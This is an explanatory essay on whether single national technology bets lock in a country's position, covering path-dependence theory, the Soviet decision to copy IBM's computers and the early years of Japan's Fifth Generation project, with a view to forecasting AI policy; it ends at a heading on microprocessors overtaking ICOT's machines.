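# National bets on computers, chips and telecoms, and what they suggest for forecasting AI

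## How could one choice fix a country's technological position for decades?

An infrastructure bet is a large national commitment to one computer design, chip technology, telecom standard or supplier, made before anyone knows which option will win. Histories of technology include many stories about such bets. In the strongest version, a few officials made one decision within a year or two that either kept their country at the front of a field or left it unable to compete, and nothing the country did in the following decades could change that.

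Four cases come up repeatedly. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's computers so that its own machines would be software-compatible, meaning they could run programs written for IBM's without changes. In the 1980s Japan ran the Fifth Generation project, a state-led attempt to overtake American computing by building machines for logical reasoning. Europe lost much of its place in chip manufacturing as the most advanced production moved to Asia, much of it to foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. And in the late 2010s governments began deciding whether to let their mobile operators buy 5G equipment from China's Huawei, above all for the radio access network, the antennas and base stations that link phones to an operator's core network.

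People now tell the same kind of story about AI. Governments are committing money to compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. Some want their own frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, while others plan to rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Export controls, rules by which a government forbids or licenses the sale of technology to certain countries or firms, limit what buyers can choose. Whether the older cases are a guide to AI depends on why an early choice would last.

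### What counts as being ahead

Technological standing is how close a country is to the best technology in a field, judged by what it can make, sell or use. Production measures the goods made in a country, whoever owns the factories. Company revenue measures what the country's firms earn, wherever their goods are made. Use measures how many people and businesses have the technology. Distance from the best is the gap, in years or product generations, between the country's best technology and the best anywhere.

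A country can do well on one measure of technological position and badly on another. A country that imports all its base stations may have excellent mobile coverage but no factories that make them. A chip designer that uses a foreign foundry adds to its home country's chip revenue but not to its chip production. So a claim that a country fell behind needs to specify the measure.

### Why an early choice might last

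Lock-in occurs when leaving an earlier choice costs more than staying with it, even if a better option exists. Three mechanisms can produce it, and national bets usually involve more than one.

Increasing returns are the best-known mechanism, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Railways are a clear example, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes in his survey *Path Dependence*. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart, and he used the same width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Later lines copied their neighbours so that trains could run from one line to the next. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one.

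Switching costs, the money a user must spend to change technologies, can keep a country tied to an old choice. Spain's track gauge differs from France's, and the mismatch has become more expensive as Spain's economy has merged into the European Union's. But according to Puffert, the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has ruled out a change. Part of the difficulty is that railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so new wheels have to fit the old rails. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users in general switch only if the gain from the new technology, discounted to today's money, exceeds the cost of switching.

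Learning curves work on the maker's side. A learning curve is a fall in unit cost by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The usual formula is

C(x) = C(1) · x^b, with learning rate = 1 − 2^b

where x is the number of units a maker has ever produced, C(1) is the cost of the first one and b is a negative number. T. P. Wright found the pattern in aircraft in 1936, with a learning rate of 20 percent, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) also takes as its example. A 20 percent rate makes b about −0.32. A maker with four times its rival's cumulative output is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 percent of the rival's. The rival can match that price only by losing money or by starting from some other advantage.

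A rival can narrow the leader's cost advantage by matching its output. Suppose the leader has made four million units and the rival one million, so the leader's cost per unit is 64 percent of the rival's. If each then makes a million a year, after four years the totals are eight million and five million, and the leader's cost is about 86 percent of the rival's. The leader keeps its original advantage only if it keeps outselling the rival four to one. A government willing to fund several years of production at a loss can therefore close much of the cost gap that comes from the leader's greater experience, provided the technology doesn't change too soon.

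The experience curve, which predicts costs from cumulative output, is less reliable than its formula suggests. When output grows at a steady rate, forecasts from cumulative output and forecasts from time alone are almost the same, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) shows formally. This matters a lot for national bets, because waiting puts a country at a disadvantage if costs fall because factories gain practice, but does little harm if they fall with time for everybody. Estimates for single firms also vary widely, and in the data behind *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) some products got less efficient as output rose. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cautions that cost curves of any shape tend to fail when the technology changes substantially. Such changes also give latecomers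 a fresh start. Planners still use the formula, which is the basis for learning effects in the *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

### Arthur's adoption model

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the argument its standard mathematical form in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which he published in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. His introductory example is an island where cars arrive all at once and no law sets which side of the road to drive on. Drivers at first choose either side. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it, and nobody could have predicted which side that would be.

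The model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of adopter. One kind naturally prefers A and the other prefers B. They arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever technology pays more at that moment, and keep it. Someone who prefers A gets

a + r·n(A) from A, and b + r·n(B) from B

where n(A) and n(B) count the people who have already adopted each, a is larger than b, and r is how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. This person switches to B once B's lead, n(B) − n(A), exceeds (a − b)/r.

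Suppose a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.5, so an adopter gets 10 from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.5 for each person who already has it. The critical lead is (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4 adopters. If ten people have A and ten have B, someone who prefers A gets 15 from A and 13 from B, and chooses A. If ten have A and fourteen have B, both are worth 15 to that person. If a fifteenth person adopts B, B is worth 15.5, and even people who prefer A choose B. Every later adopter then chooses B and widens its lead, and nothing in the model can reverse this.

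Before that point, B's lead moves up and down like a running score of coin tosses. A fair coin needs on average k² tosses to put one side k ahead. With these numbers a lead of five decides the contest, so it lasts about 25 adopters on average. In Puffert's version, the starting payoffs are the same but each earlier adopter adds only 0.1, so the critical lead is 20 and the contest lasts about 440 adopters on average. Strong increasing returns therefore make early choices matter a great deal but leave little time to make them.

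Increasing returns also make late corrections expensive. To persuade someone who prefers A to choose it over B, a government has to pay r times B's lead, minus (a − b). In the first example, that is 0.5 when B is five adopters ahead and 48 when B is a hundred ahead. Arthur concluded that a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large enough one tips the whole market and drives out the current winner.

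The result depends on his assumptions. If returns diminish with adoption, as they do for hydroelectric power when builders use up the good dam sites, the two technologies share the market in a predictable way. They can also share it if the gains from learning run out at some level of adoption. The basic model assumes that nobody owns A or B, so nobody promotes them, and that no adopter looks ahead.

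Popular stories tend to apply the model to countries without accounting for the government's size as a buyer or for adopters abroad. A government can place the first several hundred orders itself, which in a young market may be enough to settle which technology wins at home. But the adopters who matter are usually spread across the world. If a government commits its whole domestic market to B and everyone else settles on A, the country is locked in to the smaller network. The harm depends heavily on the size of the home market.

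### The keyboard, and how rare harmful lock-in is

The most famous real example is the typewriter keyboard, as described by the economic historian Paul David in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and the gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s the United States still had only perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs had no typebars to jam. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

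David's explanation was touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Teachers taught it on Remington's layout from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Meanwhile, it became cheaper for manufacturers to change their keys and more expensive to retrain the growing number of typists, so manufacturers switched to Remington's layout. David added that a later layout, which August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, was so much faster that US Navy experiments showed retraining would pay for itself within ten days. He cautioned that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

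In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. Part of that evidence was a Navy study, which they struggled to find and eventually got from a Dvorak advocacy group. As they recount in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, whose speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, and gave 18 others more practice on QWERTY, who gained 28 percent. But it compared the first test with the last for Dvorak, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for QWERTY. Using the average of the first four tests instead of the first test alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. By one expert's account, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, ran the experiment.

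A 1956 government test was better controlled. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who got more practice on QWERTY. Ergonomic studies have since put Dvorak's advantage at a few percent. Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right on the narrow question of whether the world should have switched.

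Liebowitz and Margolis also made a broader theoretical objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accept that early choices often persist, but argue that some are as good as any other and some turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They call persistence a market failure only when people knew, or could have known, of a better option that was worth the cost of reaching. They think such failures are rare because somebody stands to profit from fixing them.

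Another of Arthur's examples shows how the fix would work. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first adopters and gains 1 after every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Left to themselves, adopters all choose A, though B is worth more after thirty adoptions. A company that owned B could pay the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in total, after which B would need no help. Over a hundred adopters, B yields 1,750 in total against 1,450 for A, so the owner could recover its 90 from the difference.

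David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that this definition rules out nearly everything worth studying, because if everyone knows of a better state and would gain from moving there after paying all the costs, rational people move. He and Arthur used "lock-in" to mean a stable position that people leave only when something outside disturbs it, whether or not the position is a bad one. David also wanted to count the money people spend living with an old choice. His example in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) was the millennium bug, a legacy of old date formats in software, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to repair.

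Britain's small, badly braked coal wagons are a strong candidate for harmful lock-in, which the state had to end. Railways kept using them until after the Second World War. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, regulation protected those owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the fleet had changed. The small wagons disappeared after the government nationalised both the mines and the railways.

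Much of this dispute doesn't bear on national bets, though. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether the world adopted a worse technology, but a country that backed the losing side cares who got the factories and the profits, and it can lose those even when the better technology won. Puffert and David both note that the critics' scheme doesn't account for winners and losers. Because of the critics' objection, however, anyone who attributes a country's decline to a bad choice still has to explain why the country kept to it if switching would have left it better off.

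### Four checks for a decisive choice

According to David, a historian studying a critical turning point has to show that several paths were open, that each would have been stable once taken, and how one came to be selected. For national bets, this becomes four checks, and a choice is decisive if it passes all four.

1. A real alternative existed. The government could have chosen differently with the money, skills and suppliers it had then, without hindsight.
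2. The trend changed afterwards. The country's standing, on a stated measure, left the course it was already on. A country that was losing ground before the decision and lost it at the same pace afterwards fails here.
3. The choice caused the change. Countries that chose otherwise did differently, and nothing else from the same years, such as a budget collapse or another government's export controls, explains the break as well.
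4. Reversal was too costly. If a later government could have undone the choice at a price worth paying and didn't, the later inaction deserves a share of the blame.

Stephenson's railway gauge shows how these checks work. His rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches, so an alternative existed. Many engineers would choose a broader gauge today but don't think the benefits would justify the cost of converting, so the choice is too expensive to reverse. The second check can barely be applied, because modern railways had only just begun and there was no earlier trend to break.

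David warned that the single fork in the road is an idealisation, and that real histories pass through a series of them. A choice can therefore fail a test of whether it fixed a country's technological position and still have done the country serious harm.

Forecasters also need a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, as the starting point for a forecast. If two of twenty past national bets had proved decisive, a forecaster would start at 10 percent for the next one and adjust for its particulars. Choosing the twenty is hard because people retell the dramatic failures and forget the bets after which nothing much happened.

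## Did copying IBM's computers end the Soviet Union's chance in computing?

Historians could read the full text of the decree often blamed for the decline of Soviet computing only from 2025, and it doesn't fit the usual account very well. The Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, passed decree 1180-420, on the design and production of computers, on 30 December 1967. According to the usual account, Soviet engineers had been near the front of the field until then, the decree made them drop their own designs and copy IBM's, and the country never recovered.

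### Soviet computers before the decree

In the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and parts for them, and more than thirty plants made them, according to computer-museum.ru's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Its author, V. V. Przhiyalkovsky, was a chief designer of the copied machines and defends the decision to copy IBM. The plants made more than a dozen models, few of which could run another's programs. Even characters were encoded differently, with six bits each on the BESM-6 and seven on the Minsk-32. Customers also altered their machines, so two computers of the same model might not be compatible, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977).

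The BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, was the most admired of these machines. Shilov, in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA*, doubts that Soviet computing ever had a golden age but counts the BESM-6 as a world-level achievement. However, factories made too few of them. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, found in planning records that factories produced 17 in 1971, with main memories of 32,000 words when customers were asking for 64,000.

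Soviet officials knew about the gap with the United States long before IBM's new machines appeared. Shilov cites a classified 1955 review that counted four electronic computers in the Soviet Union and 2,284 in the United States, and warned that the gap was growing. *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2024) gives the 1967 figures as 1,470 and more than 40,000. The ratio had fallen from about 570 to one to about 27 to one, but the Soviet total had started so low that even a small increase would have reduced the ratio sharply. Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a computing researcher, nevertheless wrote to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in 1967 that the lag was growing quickly. He complained of unreliable magnetic tape, small memories and machines that arrived without software.

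Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that the Soviet Union trailed the United States 22-fold in computer output and 65-fold in computing capacity. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Soviet computer had about a third of the power of the average American one. Bodrova and her co-authors have treated these figures as background to the 1967 decree, but their 2026 article dates them to 1968. Either way, the figures describe the industry before it had made any copies of IBM machines.

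### Why planners wanted the System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers with very different speeds but a single architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats a programmer has to know. A program for a small model would also run on a large one, so a customer could buy a bigger computer without rewriting its programs.

Existing software was a large part of the IBM 360's appeal in Moscow. On 27 January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended the 360 architecture for a new Soviet series so that users could run programs that already existed. Dorodnitsyn later estimated that the Soviet stock of software in 1969 was at the American level of about 1960. The 360 also made better use of small Soviet memories. The Institute of Applied Mathematics found that its programs took up between a third and two-thirds of the memory that similar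 programs needed on the BESM-6. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), CIA analysts thought that caution mattered even more, because IBM had proved that the design worked and sold, and other Western makers had already built successful machines on it.

### The options on the table

Bodrova and colleagues show from party archives that ministries and scientists gave the leadership three options before the decree. The country could put all its resources into its own designs, buy the best foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences that came with documents, equipment and software. Officials rated licences best for cost and speed. But the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which ran many of the computer plants, argued for a series of computers based on a foreign model and compatible with its software, and it won. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) blame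 the influence of ministry interests and say that the government ignored other options from leading scientists.

Przhiyalkovsky, by contrast, recalls that nobody on the 1967 commission proposed an alternative and that domestic designers had already had their chance. Lebedev's institute was the first to plan a compatible series, but in mid-1966 the ministry rejected its report and complained that the institute wasn't interested in such a series. The other domestic candidate was the Ural family, which Bashir Rameev designed in Penza. Its models were only partly compatible, and the fastest managed about 100,000 operations a second, while the ministry wanted a range up to a million.

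The British firm ICL was available as a foreign partner, and West Germany's Siemens was another possibility. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister of the radio industry, had been negotiating with both since 1966. Their machines were based on a design licensed from the American company RCA, which used the same instructions as IBM's 360 for ordinary programs. Choosing ICL would therefore also have meant following an American architecture, but with a firm that was willing to help.

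### What the decree ordered

The ministers opened the decree by admitting that the country's computer research base and factories were weak. They then ordered a large increase in production of existing domestic models, as Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) show in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, which draws on the copy in the state archive. Factories had to make 4,291 machines in 1968–70. The radio ministry's list for 1970 covered thirteen models, including the BESM-6 and three Ural models. The country was to make 24,300 computers, build 40 plants and rebuild 56 by 1975.

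Foreign technology was a small part of the text. The planners had to find 3 to 4 million rubles in foreign currency for samples of chipmaking equipment, while planned computer output over the same three years was about 1,750 million rubles. Officials also had to open talks about licences for disc drives, printers and other peripherals. The text also covered the new compatible series, which the planners called Ryad ("row") and later the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials.

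Before the text was open to historians, Cappiello (2010) wrote in *Minding the Gap* that the ministers had voted to divert resources from domestic research to foreign licences and hardware. The text doesn't support that. But Bodrova and her co-authors agree with the critics about the longer run. They think copying a foreign model led to the gradual decline of the domestic machines, which couldn't compete with it.

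The money ran short almost at once. In June 1969 the head of the Communist Party's defence industry department reported that funding was about 36% of what the government had promised. Builders had finished 90,000 square metres of factory space in 1968 instead of the planned 126,000. By September 1969 the instrument ministry, which made computers for industrial control, had received 12 million of the 68 million extra rubles it was due, according to Bodrova and Kalinov. In early 1971, three of the twelve plants it was supposed to build were nearly complete and six had no funding. Bodrova and colleagues think the leadership wanted the money for new oil and gas fields, mainly in western Siberia.

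### Two more years of argument

The question of whom to follow remained open after the decree. The Soviet Union brought its East European allies into the project, and in January 1969 their chief designers adopted the 360 architecture. Then Rameev, by then a deputy chief designer of the series, proposed switching to the ICL and Siemens machines. The minister, Valery Kalmykov, held a meeting on 18 December 1969 to settle the matter. The CIA also concluded that the final decision had apparently come in 1969.

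*Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) prints Rameev's notes of the meeting, which may be biased because he was on the losing side. According to the notes, Sulim said that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years and that the Soviet side had no contact with IBM. ICL, in contrast, would hand over its documents and train Soviet programmers, because it hoped to compete with IBM. Dorodnitsyn, whose own commission had recommended the 360, now thought that the operating system would take at least four years and preferred ICL. Lebedev agreed with him.

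The chief designer of the series, S. A. Krutovskikh, replied that a change would delay the work by one and a half to two years or more, and that East Germany had gone too far with its own copy to start again. Keldysh wanted to work with ICL on the next generation and leave the current one unchanged. Kalmykov listed ICL's advantages but said the collaboration would not happen. Sulim and Rameev resigned.

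In these notes, nobody asks for a purely Soviet design. Even Lebedev, whom Cappiello describes as a lifelong opponent of foreign technology, argued for a partnership with the British. Sulim argued for ICL over IBM at the meeting, so when he later concluded that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one", he may well have meant that the country had picked the wrong foreign design. Cappiello quotes the remark as a judgment on giving up domestic research.

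### How cloning works, and why the copier trails

East German engineers tried to build a physical copy of an IBM computer. They took one apart, measured it, and needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach production prototypes. Soviet engineers copied mainly the architecture and designed their own electronics around parts that Soviet factories could make. The CIA judged that manuals and other technical information helped them more than examining the hardware did.

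The processor in a Soviet copy had to give the same result as IBM's for every instruction, though it could work differently. In most of these machines, an instruction starts a microprogram, a stored sequence of small steps that move data between circuits. IBM had written its microprograms for the timing of its own circuits, so they were practically useless on Soviet ones. There is some evidence that the designers of the first Soviet model, the ES-1020, used them anyway and that early machines failed as a result. The designers then had to write their own.

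Copying IBM's operating system took the Soviet bloc longer, about as much time as IBM had needed to write it. Small differences in the hardware caused many faults, and young programmers disliked the tedious work of translation. IBM's commands stayed in English, so some computer operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

Even after all this, the programs might not run. East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on an ES-1020. Many IBM programs also needed more memory and disc space than the Soviet machines had.

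IBM's successor to the 360, the System/370, reached the market in 1970–71, before the first Soviet copy of the 360 was in regular production. Its most important new feature was virtual memory, which lets a program use disc storage as if it were main memory. The bloc announced a second series, Ryad II, in 1974 and completed the first prototypes in 1976.

Anyone copying a computer has to wait until the original is on sale and its documentation is available, and then needs time to develop their own version and prepare factories to make it. Better engineers can shorten these stages, but the gap can't close completely as long as the policy is to follow IBM, and it can easily grow. CIA analysts noticed that IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into secret microprograms, which would leave the Soviet bloc with less to copy.

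In June 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the lag to grow, so that in the late 1980s Soviet users would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. A 1977 CIA report had put the overall lag in computer technology at roughly ten years.

Rameev's own figures provide a check. He counted 13,613 general-purpose computers in use in the Soviet Union on 1 January 1989 and matched the copied models with IBM machines of similar speed, in a table that Malinovsky reprints. These were the six most numerous models:

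| Soviet model | First made | In use in 1989 | IBM counterpart | First made | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 3,396 | 360/50 | 1965 | 9 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 1,872 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 1,405 | 370/145 | 1971 | 4 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 1,069 | 3031 | 1978 | 1 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 933 | 370/148 | 1977 | 6 |
| ES-1055 | 1978 | 456 | 370/155 | 1971 | 7 |

The average gap over the ten models in Rameev's table, weighted by the number in use, is a little over five years. This understates the copies' lag, because Rameev compared only nominal speed, not reliability, discs or software. The one-year gaps also understate it, because the 370/138 was a late, small member of a family that IBM had launched years earlier.

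The CIA's forecast was about right for about half the machines in use in 1989, which either matched IBM models of 1971 or earlier or dated from 1965–70 themselves. It was too pessimistic about the newest machines. The ES-1066, which Soviet factories first made in 1984, corresponded to an IBM machine of 1980.

### What the factories delivered

In 1971 the radio ministry made 5 of the 20 ES-1020s in its plan, according to Bodrova and colleagues. The ES-1020 cost one and a half times as much as the Minsk-32, an older, faster domestic design. The ministry also shipped machines without software, and six sent to the instrument ministry's organisations in 1972 stood unused.

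The CIA estimated that Soviet plants made 175 Ryad computers in 1973 and 700 in 1975. Over the five years from 1971, the whole bloc made about 1,700, which was 10 to 15 percent of what planners seem to have expected. The industry may still have beaten its target in rubles. The decree set computer output for 1975 at 2,100 million rubles, and official statistics reported 2,927 million, though the two numbers may not cover the same goods. Ministries could reach such totals without delivering many more computers to customers. In 1971 they overshot their plan mostly by counting parts that plants in the same ministry had shipped to one another, and by making extra small machines.

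The computers were often poor. Users of the medium-sized models complained of overheating and frequent breakdowns in peripherals, and dust got into the disc drives. Memories reached only about a quarter of the planned size. The CIA heard of fires at ES-1020 and ES-1022 sites and thought the circuit-board material might have contributed. The larger ES-1050 ran so hot that some units barely worked for long periods after installation. On average, the Soviet Union needed two and a half to three times as many people to run a computer as the West did.

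Copying brought some benefits. By the end of 1973 the partners had developed six models and 99 types of peripheral, according to the computer-museum.ru history. Four of the models followed the IBM 360, but the Hungarian and Czechoslovak ones were not fully compatible with the rest. The operating systems for the main line came with compilers for the most common programming languages. Soviet buyers had never received so much software with a computer.

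### Copied chips and the Western embargo

Soviet chipmakers also copied American products. The chips in the first Ryad models, the 155 series, were pin-for-pin equivalents of the 7400 series from the American company Texas Instruments, and the early circuit diagrams were identical. Production problems then forced Soviet engineers to add a transistor to maintain speed, whereas American makers treated the silicon with gold. The CIA judged from the diagrams that Soviet skill in these processes was five to seven years behind. The Ministry of the Electronic Industry later copied American microprocessors, which Malinovsky counts as a second step in the retreat after the copying of IBM.

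Chips held the computers back more than the choice of architecture did, at least in the first years. The electronics ministry delivered chips six to eight months late, and they cost far more than on the world market. The armed forces had first pick of the good ones. The allies' Ryad machines therefore contained chips from the United States, France, West Germany and Japan.

Buying those parts, or the machines to make them, often meant getting around CoCom, the committee through which the United States, its NATO allies and Japan agreed which technology to withhold from communist countries. When the committee allowed the sale of a computer, the buyer might have to accept limits on its capacity, reports on its use, or the seller's staff on site, as Cappiello describes. The Soviet bloc got a lot of equipment anyway, legally and illegally, including entire plants for making circuit boards. Soviet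 agents had also secretly obtained some IBM 360s in the mid-to-late 1960s. But Soviet buyers couldn't count on service or spare parts for smuggled equipment, and they had to work out how to use it themselves.

### Was the choice decisive?

The choice to copy IBM's computers passes the first of the four checks for a decisive choice and partly passes the fourth, but does badly on the second and third.

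The Soviet Union had a real alternative in 1969, when ICL was offering to help and several senior people wanted to accept. Polish engineers had taken a similar route, building the Odra computers under a British licence, and the CIA called that line successful. Poland preferred it to its assigned Ryad model, of which it had made only one prototype by 1975. The purely domestic alternative is weaker, because Soviet factories managed to make so few BESM-6s. Both routes would have relied on the same Soviet chips, and an ICL deal would probably also have needed CoCom's approval.

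Soviet software was about nine years behind in 1969, by Dorodnitsyn's estimate, and Soviet computers were seven to ten years behind in the mid-1970s. These figures measure different things, but they give no sign that the Soviet Union was catching up and then stopped.

Cappiello makes the best case for a turning point, arguing that the decree tied Soviet progress to the decisions of its adversaries and drove some of its best researchers out of the field. She says 1967 mattered so much because American export rules for Eastern Europe were loosening in the same months, which made foreign technology look like a cheap substitute for research. Her argument has some force for the most powerful computers, because the BESM-6 had been a world-class machine and the copied series, Ryad, was designed around what IBM had already done. But some domestic projects continued, and the armed forces kept their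 own. Ryad made up only about 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer output in 1975, though CIA analysts believed that some of the rest was copied too, including the M-6000, a widely made control computer they traced to a Hewlett-Packard design.

It is hard to blame the choice of IBM for what went wrong, because East Germany copied the same IBM family under the same embargo, and its ES-1040 was reliable and ran IBM's own software. East Germany probably did better because it had better engineering and closer contact with West German firms. The Soviet versions suffered from late chips, bad disc drives and a shortage of programmers, which a domestic series would have faced as well. Shilov, too, blames causes common to all Soviet industry. The 2.8-fold cut in funding in the same years hit the domestic expansion as well as the copies. Cappiello's own account also gives a large role to central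 planning, secrecy and the embargo.

Leaving the IBM path became harder each year. In December 1969, supporters of that path estimated that a switch would set the work back one to two years. By 1980 the bloc was locked in, because its factories, trained staff and large body of programs all depended on IBM's architecture. The CIA expected the bloc to need about seven years to recover what it had spent. Leaving would have been easier in 1974, when the partners were planning their second series, but they decided to follow the System/370 even more closely than they had followed the 360.

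## What did Japan bet on in the Fifth Generation project, and what did the bet cost?

Japanese companies also copied IBM's architecture, with far better results than the Soviet ministries. Fujitsu and Hitachi began selling mainframes that ran IBM software in the mid-1970s, and by 1979 Fujitsu was selling more computers in Japan than IBM's subsidiary. Around then the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, began planning a computer of original design. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, who says that Japanese computers had by then reached the level of the best foreign ones, so officials wanted to develop leading technology of their own and accept the risks.

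MITI's committees held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. The ministry announced the project in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. In 1982 it set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology, or ICOT, to run the project. The first four generations of computers had differed in their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense chips, but the fifth was supposed to differ in how it computed.

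### From rules to a language to a machine

The wager had three steps, and each depended on the one before it. The first was to express knowledge as logical rules. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* names logical inference over stored knowledge as the core operation of future computing. ICOT began with Prolog, a language that came out of work by Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille and the logician Robert Kowalski in the early 1970s, as *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules:

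```
parent(kenji, yumi).
parent(yumi, aya).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are the facts that Kenji is a parent of Yumi and that Yumi is a parent of Aya. The third is a rule, in which ":-" means "if" and capital letters stand for anyone. X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. To find Kenji's grandchildren, a user types grandparent(kenji, Who). The computer puts Kenji in place of X, finds his child Yumi, then finds Yumi's child Aya. If Yumi had no children, it would go back and try any other child of Kenji's in the list. This is called backtracking. The programmer supplies the facts and rules, and the computer does the searching. Each use of a fact or rule counts as one logical inference, so this question takes three.

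Searches like this seemed to suit a computer with many processors, since each processor could follow a different branch of the family. So the second step was to find one language for programming such a machine. Prolog wasn't good enough because it had no proper way to make one process wait for another's result. While visiting ICOT, Ehud Shapiro designed a concurrent variant of Prolog. ICOT's Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler language, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1.

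In KL1 a rule can carry a condition, and a process waits until it has enough information to check that condition. JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993), which published Furukawa's account in full, gives the example of a ticket machine that waits until someone pushes a button, then issues a 160-yen ticket if it was the 160-yen button. Once a condition holds, the processor commits to that rule and never goes back to try another. This made parallel programs much easier to run, but it removed backtracking, and with it the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI. Furukawa concedes that this was a serious loss. ICOT's programmers had to write the search themselves or use a theorem prover they had built on top of KL1.

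The third step was to build machines specially for the language. Ringwood's *Metalogic machines* describes this approach as working from the middle outwards, with the language chosen first, the hardware designed below it and the applications built above it. ICOT's first machine, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), had one processor and ran a version of Prolog at about 35,000 inferences a second. That beat its target of matching the world's fastest Prolog system, which ran on an American DEC computer. ICOT made about 100 PSIs for researchers. The PSI's successor was ten times faster and a sixth of the size, mainly because it had a better compiler (the program that translates a programming language into machine instructions) and internal design.

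The Parallel Inference Machine, or PIM, came last, in five models. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists the largest, PIM/p, with up to 512 processors in groups of eight with shared memory. ICOT's leaflet *What is PIM?* gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 rule applications a second for one processor on a simple list-joining test, and extrapolates to about 250 million for the full machine. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and his colleagues report a measured speed of 150 million inferences a second. The 1981 plan had called for between 100 million and a billion from about a thousand processors, so ICOT reached that range with about half as many.

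### Money and people

MITI paid the whole budget, about ¥54 billion over eleven years. JIPDEC divides it by stage:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget (¥ billion) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | 8.3 | The PSI machine and basic software |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | 21.6 | Small and medium subsystems, and the move to parallel computing |
| Final | 1989–92 | 24.3 | PIM, its operating system and trial applications |

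The final stage ran a year longer than planned. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts the total cost to $417 million, but JIPDEC's exchange rates for each year give about $327 million. IBM was spending more than $5 billion a year on research, development and engineering in the late 1980s, so the whole project cost Japan about as much as IBM spent on this work in a month.

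ICOT started with about 40 researchers, all under 35, on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies. In fiscal 1991, when spending peaked, it had 90 researchers of its own and about 500 more people working under contract at companies (Uchida 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*). By April 1993 ICOT had 40 people and the companies had 50.

### How ordinary microprocessors overtook PIM

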